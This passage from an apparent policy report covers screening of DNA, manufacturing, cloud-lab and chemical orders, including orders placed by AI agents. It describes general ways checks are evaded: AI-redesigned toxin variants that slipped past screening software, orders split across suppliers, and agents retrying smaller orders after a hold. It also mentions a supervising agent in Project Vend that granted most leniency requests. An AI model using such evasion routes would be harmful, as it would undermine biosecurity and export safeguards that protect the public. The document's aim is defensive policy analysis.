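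A long exact match is hardly ever a coincidence, because there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of just 50 nucleotides. Most false positives occur because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. For example, a gene that helps a cell digest sugar may closely match one in a listed bacterium but be useless to anyone who wants to cause harm. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers could exempt matching sequences that posed no known pathogenic or toxic risk, according to *Providers* (2025), a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

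The vaccine laboratory's gene is a real match, so an employee reviews the order. Gammack describes this procedure from inside a DNA company in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA. Here it might confirm that the scientist works at the university, the laboratory is equipped for the virus, and the project needs this gene.

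A match means only that the order needs an explanation. People who develop vaccines and antidotes need to work with the sequences that screening is meant to control, so a supplier that refused every match would mainly obstruct them. The supplier checks the customer to distinguish a vaccine laboratory from someone with no good reason to have the gene.

ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, summarises guidance that suppliers should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern, not just the person who pays. Under the guidance, everyone involved should also record transfers, so that the DNA can be traced if the laboratory passes it on. If the supplier can't resolve its doubts, it can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

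### From guidance to conditions on funding

In 2006, a newspaper placed a test order that drew attention to the lack of rules. According to a later report from JCVI, a genomics research institute, a federal advisory board recommended the same year that the US government issue screening guidelines. Companies acted before the government did. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The protocol covered sequences, customers, records and warnings to the authorities, and the members updated it in 2017.

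The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed with voluntary guidance in October 2010. Its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) covered only double-stranded DNA and addressed only the companies that sold it. The October 2023 revision, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), added users and other nucleic acids. It still recommended screening for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, but said that screening should eventually include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

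A supplier can mechanically compare an order with a list of regulated organisms. Deciding whether a sequence contributes to disease is harder, because the supplier needs to know what the sequence does, and the functions of many genes are unknown.

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from OSTP, the White House science office, recommended that suppliers screen purchases. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gives 26 April 2025 as the starting date. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. For example, Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* states that the company "self-attests" to complying.

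On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's starting date, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* treats the framework as cancelled, whereas Ram (2026), a legal commentary dated 2 October, treats it as still in force. Ram warned that on 13 October the framework would shift from testing a sequence's resemblance to testing its function, and that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on applying the new test. A replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

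### What the November 2026 policy requires

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). The most detailed account of its terms is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for broader screening laws. The article's main point is that the government will now check what suppliers previously only declared.

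| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What suppliers check | Each window of 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Evidence of compliance | The supplier's own statement | Certification as an "Adherent Supplier", with tests by NIST |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
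| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From suppliers and directly from screeners |

Certified suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers (fourth row) print DNA in the customer's laboratory, so no outside company sees an order. Under the new policy, the machine itself performs the check, although limited offline use is possible under conditions that NIST has verified.

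Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy DNA from certified suppliers. Violators can immediately lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control who orders DNA and how.

Much of the guidance does not exist yet. NIST has to write the standards for screening and for verifying customers, maintain the list and algorithm that determine what is a sequence of concern, test screeners and suppliers, and standardise how and when they report. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but NIST's duties depend on available funding. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the money is assured, but regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026),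 a Chinese summary of a news report in Science.

Other specialists quoted there were also cautious. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague, thought the minimum length left a gap, and expected a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the policy covers only newly made benchtop machines. It encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use. Gronvall also noted that people can obtain dangerous organisms without synthetic DNA, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

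### Buyers and suppliers outside the policy

Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal research money can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The policy says agencies should encourage its use for all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for enforcing this. Suppliers that serve customers both with and without federal research money may well screen everyone, since running two procedures would be awkward, but suppliers with only private customers have little reason to start screening.

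S. 3741, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January, would close this gap by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). In mid-November NTI was still urging sponsors to merge the bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Neither bill can carry over into that Congress, so supporters would have to reintroduce the text.

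Support for a screening law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports on a letter of 3 June calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, its signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They give up little by signing, since, as ChinaTalk notes, most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers. But many suppliers want a law too, because a company that screens now can lose business to one that doesn't.

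States could also set their own requirements. Gammack describes California's Assembly Bill 1864 as seeking similar requirements within the state, and worries that differing state laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. Buyers at California's public universities already face state requirements as well as federal ones.

*KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen*, an article from a German trade site, reported in June 2026 that the European Union did not require suppliers to screen DNA orders. The EU's AI Act addresses biological risk by regulating the developers of AI models and does not cover the companies that make DNA. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers will have to meet them to sell to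 American laboratories. Suppliers with few American customers have less incentive to comply. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and many of them may have enough business at home.

### What screening costs and how much it covers

Suppliers have good commercial reasons to keep their flag rates and refusals private, and the public evidence on costs consists mostly of what insiders say. Gammack writes that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away revenue. Gronvall told the public broadcaster KPBS (2019) that software does most of the screening, but when an order comes close to a match, a highly paid employee has to find out who is ordering and whether they are allowed to. The cost of that employee does not fall, even as DNA keeps getting cheaper.

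Follow-up takes a larger share of revenue as order prices fall. Suppose, using invented figures, that one order in 50 needs follow-up, and each follow-up takes an hour and a half from someone who costs $80 an hour. That is $120 per flagged order, or $2.40 averaged over all orders. If the average order is worth $100, follow-up takes 2.4% of revenue. If the average price falls to $30 and nothing else changes, it takes 8%, and a competitor that skips the checks can charge 8% less.

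The number of false positives therefore matters even to a supplier that cares a great deal about safety. Halving them would bring the 8% down to a little over 4% and spare honest scientists a delay. Employees with fewer pointless matches to review would probably also check each one more carefully.

The German article puts the consortium's members at about 80% of the world's capacity for making DNA, but that figure doesn't show how many suppliers screen. Suppose, again as an invented example, that ten large companies make 80% of the DNA and fifty small ones make the rest. If only the ten screen, five out of six suppliers don't, even though 80% of the DNA comes from suppliers that do. The share of DNA reflects what honest customers experience, but the share of suppliers matters more for safety, because anyone trying to avoid the checks needs only one supplier that doesn't make them.

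In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit focused on preventing pandemics, set targets for DNA suppliers. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to suppliers that screen, reaching both targets exactly would leave 28% of all suppliers either not screening both orders and customers or failing the test. They also want enough uncertainty about each supplier's methods that a bad actor can't easily tell which ones would let an order through. Finally, they want legitimate customers to still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble. Without that target, a screening programme could meet the others by turning people away.

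The present system, which Gammack calls an honor system, can't show whether companies are anywhere near those figures. NIST's tests of suppliers should produce the first official evidence, though only for suppliers that seek certification.

### Sequences redesigned by AI

Most screening software checks whether an order resembles something already in a database. AI protein design tools can weaken this method because they can propose a molecule that is meant to do the same thing as a known one but resembles it less.

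A study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested how serious the problem was. According to the German article, a team led by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, used freely available AI tools to rewrite 72 controlled toxins into more than 70,000 variants. Common screening programs missed most or nearly all of them, depending on the program. The test took place entirely on computers, and as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Changing a protein often breaks it, so some of the missed variants were probably harmless, and a program that did not flag those made no mistake. The German article overstates the findings when it says the variants kept their function.

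Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared, and the fixes caught some, but not all, of the variants that the programs had missed. The episode is an encouraging example of how researchers and companies can handle such a discovery, and it suggests that screeners need regular retesting. A certificate from NIST would be weak evidence of how well a program performs against design tools released a year later. For this reason, NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

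Screening can also miss a dangerous order when each part looks harmless, as with the stalker's errands. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, working with companies and Rice University, developed an algorithm called GED that judges an order as a whole. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that it caught every disguised sequence in the test data without a false alarm. The researchers shared their test data with international standards bodies.

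A screening program with a perfect score on prepared data may still raise many false alarms in use. If it makes no errors on 300 harmless orders, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below about 1%. For a supplier with 50,000 orders a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 false alarms. The harmless orders in a test may also be easier to classify than those that laboratories send. The program can check only the orders it receives, so it doesn't help with orders held by another supplier.

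Monrad and colleagues no longer think that checking gene-length DNA is enough by itself, because techniques for assembling DNA have improved. They are working on screening shorter sequences, on benchtop machines and on algorithms that resist AI-assisted evasion. They are optimistic about the next few years, but acknowledge that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would put their effort elsewhere.

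### When an AI agent places the order

Suppliers check the sequences in an AI agent's order as they would in any other. None of the duties that NTI lists depends on whether a person or software placed the order, so a supplier doesn't need to detect agents by their behaviour or flag orders that come through an API. Laboratories that automate their work will place more and more of these orders, nearly all of them routine.

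Customer screening, unlike order screening, assumes a person who can explain the work and an institution that can confirm it. In its guidance on benchtop machines, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes sellers establishing the legitimacy of both the individual customer and the institution. An AI agent is neither, so suppliers should treat it as the means by which an order arrives and check the scientist and laboratory it is ordering for.

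If the agent has a delegation credential, the supplier can quickly confirm that the laboratory authorised it to buy DNA. This is enough for a harmless sequence but not for a sequence of concern, because a laboratory manager who let an agent reorder routine supplies may never have considered that it could order a virus gene.

Suppliers now learn less from asking about the intended use, because a language model can write a fluent description in seconds, whether or not the project exists. Previously, a person who knew little about the work would struggle to describe a believable project. A dishonest person can also use a chatbot to write the answer, so the problem isn't limited to orders that agents place. The remedy in both cases is to rely less on the customer's description and more on facts that somebody else can confirm, such as the institution's approval of the project, which a supplier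 can check by telephoning the biosafety officer. This takes longer and adds to the workload that worries Esvelt.

The customer may also have nobody who can explain the order. If an AI agent both designed and ordered the sequence, the scientist in charge may first learn of the match when the supplier calls. The call is worth making even when everyone involved is honest, because if the agent has misunderstood its instructions, the scientist can stop it before any DNA is made.

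Suppliers could let agents order freely unless an order matches a sequence of concern, in which case a named scientist would have to confirm it. The scientist would log in separately, see which part of the sequence caused the match, and state what the sequence was for. Upwork already requires a similar step for contracts and payments. Because only matches would need confirmation, this should cause little consent fatigue. The agent's credential could also exclude sequences of concern.

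An AI agent with no accountable person or organization behind it should fail the customer check, if the supplier does one. The agent also has no laboratory to receive the DNA, but it could hire someone to accept the delivery. This makes the recommendation to verify every recipient more important than it was when customers received their own orders. A delivery address may not show who will use the DNA.

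Benchtop synthesizers complicate screening because an agent that controls a laboratory's own machine doesn't place an order with anyone, and the manufacturer may have checked the customer years earlier. The Johns Hopkins guidance suggests verified user accounts and asks the institution to ensure that only legitimate users have access. If an agent works through a scientist's account, the machine's records will show the scientist's name. Separate accounts for agents would be better, for the same reasons that separate keys are better for purchasing. The new requirement for authorisation by a verified screener should catch known hazards whoever is logged in, but only on machines new enough to have it.

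Monrad and colleagues warn that many current screening protocols may be inadequate against today's AI agents without further patches. Their proposed remedies focus more on sequences and machines than on identity checks. They also hope to develop better ways to report signs of misuse to law enforcement, which could help with agents too. An agent can easily send enquiries to many suppliers, and each supplier would see only its own refusal. A screener that serves several suppliers and reports directly to the authorities is more likely to notice the pattern.

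### What other sellers could copy

DNA suppliers can screen what they are asked to make because each order contains the full sequence. A customer who lies about the purpose still has to send the true sequence. A freelancer receives only a description of the errand, which may be accurate without revealing the purpose. For example, either an estate agent or a burglar could ask for a photograph of a building's entrance at 6 p.m.

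Screening also needs a hazard that can be defined. For DNA, governments began with lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but suppliers have been left waiting for guidance as screening moves from what a sequence resembles to what it does. Sellers of hazardous chemicals can also work from lists. Defining the hazard is harder for contract manufacturers, because a drawing shows a part's shape but often not its use. It is hardest for errands, where a list can cover only a few flagrant cases, such as opening accounts in false names. The danger of most other errands depends on who the customer and target are and what the other errands are, and a list of forbidden tasks doesn't include that information.

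DNA synthesis also has relatively few sellers because it takes expensive equipment and expertise, so a regulator can hope to reach most of them. Even so, a fifth of capacity may lie outside the industry's own scheme after 17 years. On RentAHuman, a customer whom one worker turns down can ask any of several hundred thousand others. Only the platform, which sees every job, could screen customers and orders as a DNA supplier does.

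Screening is also easier for DNA suppliers because their customers are mostly laboratories, which expect questions about dangerous material and employ people who can answer them. A supplier can hold an order for a virus gene for two days while it calls a university. A person who wants a parcel collected the same afternoon has no biosafety officer to answer such questions, and a freelance platform that required an equally well-documented reason for every errand would lose most of its honest customers.

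## Checking orders at contract manufacturers and remote laboratories

A contract manufacturer receives a complete design, just as a DNA supplier receives a complete sequence, but the design rarely shows what the part is for. Manufacturers therefore depend heavily on what they can learn about the customer and the intended use. Export law already gives them reasons to ask about both, whether the order comes from a person or an AI agent.

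### From upload to shipment

Xometry, an American company that sells machined and 3D-printed parts online, can price many parts automatically. The customer uploads a CAD file (a digital model of the part) and chooses a material, process and quantity. Software returns a price and delivery time, and the customer pays. Dassault Systèmes' *Xometry* describes an add-in that offers this service inside two widely used design programs. An AI agent that can operate either program could design a bracket and order it without opening a web browser.

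According to its *Terms and Conditions of Sale*, Xometry UK does no manufacturing itself and need not tell customers which workshop makes their parts. The platform has the customer's account and payment details, but the workshop may know little beyond the part it is making.

The machinist who plans the cuts may be the first person to look closely at such an order. Machinists look for walls too thin to cut and holes in the wrong place, and have little reason to ask what the part will do. At a small shop that quotes by email, someone reads the drawing earlier, before setting a price. An electronics assembler receives a circuit-board layout and a list of components, and an engineer typically checks that the components fit and are available. The board's function may not be recognisable until the customer loads software onto it.

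Remote laboratories, or cloud labs, need even less conversation with customers. The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science* describes customers logging in to run experiments on automated instruments and robots. According to Drug Discovery & Development, the method a customer enters must be complete enough to run without further discussion, or the lab would have no advantage over an ordinary contract research company. This suits AI agents, which can easily write structured instructions. Staff still load materials and maintain the machines, but they don't need to understand the experiment to do so.

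### Export controls and red flags

American manufacturers work under two main sets of export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military goods and services. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other goods, including "dual-use" items with civilian and military applications. Items on the EAR's control list have a classification number, and other goods under the EAR are labelled EAR99. An ordinary bracket is usually EAR99 and rarely needs an export licence.

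Even an EAR99 item can need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR, therefore encourages exporters to check every customer against the Consolidated Screening List, a government list of restricted parties. Software can do this quickly, but a listed company may own an unlisted one. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains a rule that would extend restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. Stakes would be combined, so two listed owners with 30% and 20% would be enough. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027.

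Besides the lists, exporters have BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, guidance that dates from 1996. Under it, an exporter may normally rely on what a customer says and has no general duty to investigate unless it notices a "red flag", a circumstance suggesting an illicit use or destination. It must then ask about the end use, end user and destination. If the answers don't explain the red flag, going ahead could count as knowingly breaking the rules.

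Exporters can't avoid this duty by staying ignorant. BIS warns against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. For ordinary parts, an automatic quote page with no question about end use is probably acceptable, but it would be much harder to defend removing the comment box because customers kept mentioning uses that raised concerns.

BIS lists 29 red flags. Many of the later ones concern advanced chips, but most of the first dozen apply to almost any exporter. They include a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, knows little about the product's performance or declines routine training, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. In one example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. It is unclear whether the last flag, about customers with listed owners, still applies. BIS's published text marks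 it as suspended along with the ownership rule, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) treats it as still in force.

An honest company's agent could raise several of these flags. It might decline training because it has no authority to buy any, give a vague answer because nobody told it what the part was for, or order lasers for a bakery by mistake. A call to someone at the company would probably clear up each case. Sellers shouldn't add "ordered by software" as a thirtieth flag, because routine purchasing agents would raise it every day.

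### A bracket and a controlled part

Suppose a company that makes camera mounts gives its AI purchasing agent a valid account with Xometry. The agent orders 40 aluminium brackets for a shop display, and a week later it orders a mounting plate for a military aircraft. The plate's drawing is marked as export-controlled.

| Check | Bracket | Mounting plate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name against restricted-party lists | No match | No match |
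| ITAR/EAR option on the quote | Not needed for an EAR99 part | The agent should select it but doesn't |
| Wording on the drawing | No export warning | Export warning |
| Result | The order goes ahead | Staff pause the order and contact the customer |

No check stops the order for the brackets. Xometry tells customers not to select the ITAR/EAR option for EAR99 parts. It can send those parts to any supplier in its global network.

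The plate is different because the warning on its drawing conflicts with the agent's choice. Xometry asks about export controls at the start of the quote and again at checkout, so the agent has missed two prompts. Xometry pauses such an order regardless of where the part would be made. Its staff ask a responsible person at the customer's company for the part's classification number, or for an email stating that no export controls apply. If in doubt, they treat the part as ITAR, and they never send clearly marked ITAR work to a supplier outside the ITAR scheme. The pause has to come before the drawing is sent to a foreign workshop, because sending a controlled drawing there can itself be an illegal export.

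Knowing that an AI agent placed the orders would change neither decision, since staff would also call a human buyer who overlooked the option and would not call one who ordered the brackets. It would help with the follow-up, however, because the agent may have guessed the answer and staff need to reach someone who knows. On the call, staff would also learn whether the company wanted the plate at all.

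Checking the wording on drawings causes some false alarms, because some companies print a warning that a drawing "may" contain controlled information whether or not it does. Xometry routinely sees such warnings and asks customers to be specific, because a vague warning can delay a harmless part.

The check can also miss a controlled part if an agent uploads the 3D model without the drawing that carries the warning, even if nobody meant to hide anything. The company using the agent could prevent this by recording each part's classification in its own database and requiring a person to approve orders for controlled parts.

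### Rules on printed firearms

Manufacturers that don't export must still avoid making illegal weapons. Since 1 July 2026, it has been a crime in Colorado to knowingly make a working firearm with a 3D printer or a CNC mill, a computer-controlled machine that cuts parts from solid material. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1144* also covers large-capacity magazines, rapid-fire devices, and unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism. It exempts federally licensed gun manufacturers and accredited gunsmithing courses, but not machine shops in general. It doesn't cover other gun components or parts for props.

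Six states, including Colorado, tightened their rules on printed or untraceable guns in the first half of 2026, according to News From The States' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. California already allowed only state-licensed manufacturers to make guns with 3D printers, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1263* (2025).

The word "knowingly" in Colorado's law protects a shop that a customer has deceived. It may also protect a shop whose software accepted a file that nobody reviewed, which gives shops a reason not to review files. One version of a Washington bill also covered people who recklessly make a frame or receiver, according to Washington State Legislature's *2320-S AMH MARS ADAM 259* (2026). Under that standard, a shop that ignored obvious warning signs could be guilty.

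New York and California have also passed laws that could eventually lead to checks built into the machines themselves. According to Fortune (2026), software would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts and reject similar ones. New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) applies to machines that cut as well as those that print. If a New York machine shop bought a new mill, the mill would then automatically screen the design for every job, including jobs from AI agents.

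Neither requirement is in force, and both depend on the technology working. A New York working group will first decide whether the technology is feasible. California's requirement depends on a suitable standard from ASTM International, an industry standards body, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026). If ASTM has published none by 1 July 2029, the state can stop checking for one. Legislators also dropped an exemption for industrial printers, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), so commercial printing services could be subject to the same rule as hobbyists.

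The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the required algorithms can't do what New York wants and that people can build their own printers from widely available equipment. Home-built printers matter less here, since someone who can make a part at home has no need to order it, but unreliable matching would affect contract manufacturers directly. Thubron reports makers' objection that gun components can resemble ordinary mechanical parts (*California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*). If the software rejected anything roughly similar to a gun part, it would block hinges and brackets, but if it required a close match, it would miss many redesigned gun parts.

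Manufacturers also have their own rules. Xometry has a separate firearms policy. Midlands3D, a small British printing service, interprets the UK's Firearms Act as forbidding it from making any item that could go into a firearm, and calls this a complex challenge. Taken literally, the rule would cover springs and screws, so staff have to judge each case.

### Checks at remote laboratories

Unlike a contract research company, a remote laboratory may not have to know what experiment a customer wants. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) treated this privacy as both a selling point and a security concern. Remote laboratories charged about half as much as conventional ones, and an average experiment at Emerald Cloud Laboratory, a remote laboratory, cost $25. Low prices help honest researchers with small budgets but also widen the group of people a laboratory might need to check.

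A remote laboratory has one advantage over a machine shop, because the customer must submit every step in a form that software can read. *OmnyraCloud* (Mathew) proposes a screener that uses a language model to assess the whole procedure in five stages. Mathew argues that individually harmless steps can add up to a dangerous experiment, even if it uses no synthetic DNA that a supplier could have caught. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a screener that turns the procedure into a graph of connected steps and applies rules that a laboratory can adjust, including rules on hazardous waste and on what the facility can handle.

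Fixed rules are easier to audit, while a language model may handle unfamiliar experiments better. Both systems are at an early stage, and Gault built one of them at a hackathon in April. For now, a laboratory could use such tools to choose which procedures a biologist should read before the robots start. Neither would help much if the customer sent a mislabelled sample, because the written procedure would look normal.

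Another approach relies less on the content of an order and more on the customer. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three tiers of checks for users of biological AI tools, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. It argues that content filters suit biology badly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new design will do. A remote laboratory could similarly let any verified customer run routine protein tests but require an institution's approval for work with dangerous microbes. If an AI agent places the order, the laboratory would check the scientist responsible, as a DNA supplier should.

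### What a design leaves out

A short metal tube with a threaded end might be part of a lamp, a telescope or a gun. The drawing gives its size, its material and how precisely to cut it. These details sometimes narrow the possibilities, since an expensive heat-resistant alloy would be odd in a lamp, but they rarely show what the tube is for.

Honest customers also withhold information. A phone maker doesn't want a workshop to learn about a hinge for an unreleased model, and suppliers compete on how well they keep such secrets. Stratasys, for example, advertises secure handling of design files from upload to delivery. People who design new products often refuse to discuss the end use out of ordinary caution, even though such a refusal is the first of BIS's red flags.

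### Orders divided among suppliers

Even a workshop that recognised its own part might not recognise the assembly. A bill that the Washington State Legislature passed this year defines "assault weapon" to include a combination of parts from which someone could assemble one, if the same person has or controls them all. Three workshops that each make one part can't tell whether one person has or controls all the parts.

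Dividing an order isn't suspicious in itself, since most manufacturers buy metal parts from one firm and circuit boards from another. An AI agent might spread its orders more widely than a human buyer would, because it can ask thirty suppliers for quotes in an afternoon and order each part from the cheapest. An online platform can notice a dangerous combination of parts more easily than its workshops can, because it holds every design the customer uploaded, but a customer can use several platforms.

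Asking for the end use and the end user is the cheapest remedy. A dishonest customer can lie, but a specific answer gives the supplier something to compare with the part, the business and the delivery address. Asking about every screw would produce many meaningless answers, so it makes more sense to limit the question to a few classes of item, such as export-controlled parts, gun frames and experiments with dangerous microbes, and to have a named person at the customer's company confirm the reply.

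If a supplier keeps records of the design, the stated use, the recipient and the account that placed the order, investigators who find one piece of a weapon can trace the others. Crowell & Moring note that the EAR already requires exporters to keep records. On the customer's side, Foley & Lardner advise manufacturers to make sure they can reconstruct why a purchasing agent made a decision, which would help a company show that an odd order was a mistake.

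Only shared order data could reveal a divided order before delivery, but sharing it raises serious problems. Drawings are trade secrets, and many suppliers have signed contracts that forbid them to pass drawings on. Competition law is another obstacle, because rival workshops could use each other's customer names, quantities and prices to divide the market or keep prices high. Comparing digital fingerprints of the files, instead of the files themselves, would not reveal a divided order, because fingerprints show only whether two suppliers have received the same design, and the pieces of a divided order are different designs.

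The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sends suppliers some warnings without showing them each other's orders. It uses industry, news reports and government data to identify attempts to buy controlled goods illegally, then writes to companies that might receive the orders. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that a "Project Guardian" request asks a company to look out for a particular buyer or item, refuse or suspend any such order, and contact BIS. A "red flag" letter warns a company that an existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of goods. Both depend on officials already suspecting someone, so they wouldn't expose an unknown buyer who was collecting parts from three workshops.

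A neutral clearing house might detect worrying combinations of orders spread across several suppliers. Suppliers could report only the recipient and the class of item, for the few classes that already get closer checks, and leave out prices and drawings. The clearing house would alert a supplier only when several orders for one recipient formed such a combination. These limits would avoid most of the risk to trade secrets and competition, though suppliers would still want the competition authority's approval first. The clearing house would also flag honest repair companies that buy many controlled parts, so a supplier that receives an alert should question the customer rather than automatically refuse the order.

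## Holding, questioning and reporting a suspicious order

Questioning a customer takes time, so a seller has to decide what to do with the order in the meantime, whose answer to accept, and what to do if nobody answers. Sellers of opioids, chemicals and explosives ingredients had legal duties on these points long before AI agents could place orders. They must send suspicious-order reports, which notify an authority that an order looks unusual or illicit. Some drug distributors failed to send required reports, while banks, which have a similar duty, sent more than some authorities could process.

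### From flag to decision

Suppose a company that maintains swimming pools has an AI purchasing agent. The agent orders ten times the usual amount of a chemical that the EU restricts because criminals can make explosives from it, and the supplier's software flags the quantity.

The supplier should hold the order before shipping anything, because a hold is usually easier to undo than a delivery. The hold should also cover further orders from the same customer for the same goods. Otherwise an agent that receives an error message may try again with a smaller quantity or split the purchase into several orders, even if nobody told it to evade a check. The supplier should say when it expects to decide, because an agent working to a deadline may otherwise buy the goods elsewhere, and the customer will then receive two deliveries if the supplier later releases the held order.

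The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) offers a short list of questions for sellers to ask. It covers explosives precursors, the chemicals that go into home-made explosives. Before selling a restricted precursor to a business, the seller must request proof of identity of an individual entitled to represent the business; the business's trade, address and registration number; and the intended use. The seller then judges whether the use fits the trade. The seller can skip these questions if it has verified the customer within the past year and the order doesn't differ significantly from earlier ones. It could therefore skip them for the pool company's usual monthly order, but not for the tenfold order.

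An AI agent can forward an identity document, but it can't be the individual entitled to represent the company, and its description of the intended use proves little. The supplier therefore needs to contact the accountable party through a channel the agent doesn't control.

Replying to the email address on the order is the worst way to confirm it, since the agent probably reads that inbox. Calling a telephone number in the order is little better, because software can now answer calls in a natural voice. The supplier should instead call a number from the company register or the contract that opened the account, and ask for a named person. A freelance platform could ask a private customer to log in separately and confirm the job with the identity document they used to sign up. These checks will find an honest principal who doesn't know about the order, but they won't expose someone who set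 up the account dishonestly.

The seller should also have a person decide whether to release a held order. In Project Vend, the supervising agent approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused, so a seller's chatbot might release nearly all the orders it reviewed.

| What the supplier learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| The agent misread a stock figure | Corrects the order, ships it and notes the mistake |
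| The company has won a contract for more pools and sends a copy | Ships the order and keeps the copy |
| The company wants the chemical but can't explain the quantity | Refuses and reports |
| The company has no purchasing agent and knows nothing about the order | Refuses, reports and locks the account |
| Nobody answers by the deadline | Cancels, and reports if other signs also point to misuse |

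Under the EU regulation, a seller may refuse a suspicious transaction but must still report the attempt. This makes sense because the customer can go straight to another seller.

The seller must keep the customer's identity details and stated use for 18 months. The seller would be wise to also record what made the order suspicious, whom the staff called and on which number, what that person said, and who made the decision. If the customer later complains, or the police ask why the order went out, the seller can show its reasons.

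Honest customers will sometimes lose an order this way and should be able to challenge the refusal. The EU regulation lets people appeal when an authority refuses them a licence, but not when a shop refuses their order, so the seller would need to set up its own appeal process. The seller could tell the customer which fact is missing, such as who authorised the purchase, and invite them to send it to an employee who didn't make the first decision. If the seller has reported the order, it shouldn't mention the report to the customer, because that could warn a suspect.

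### Opioid orders that nobody investigated

Since 1971, US rules have required distributors of controlled drugs to run a system for spotting suspicious orders and to report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern, according to the text on the legal website FindLaw. Congress wrote the duty into statute in 2018. The U.S. Code's *Suspicious orders* section also requires each company's system to comply with privacy law, and directs the government to share information from the reports with the states. According to DEA's *Suspicious Orders Report System (SORS)*, a central database for the reports opened on 23 October 2019, one day before the deadline Congress set.

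All three signs compare an order with earlier ones, so they work equally well whether a pharmacist or an AI agent placed it. The signs can also have innocent causes. DEA's *Civil Unrest Q&A Suspicious Order Reporting* discusses pharmacies that order unusually large amounts because looters have emptied their shelves or because neighbouring pharmacies have closed. The law doesn't define how large is too large. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) explains that each company decides whether to set thresholds and at what level.

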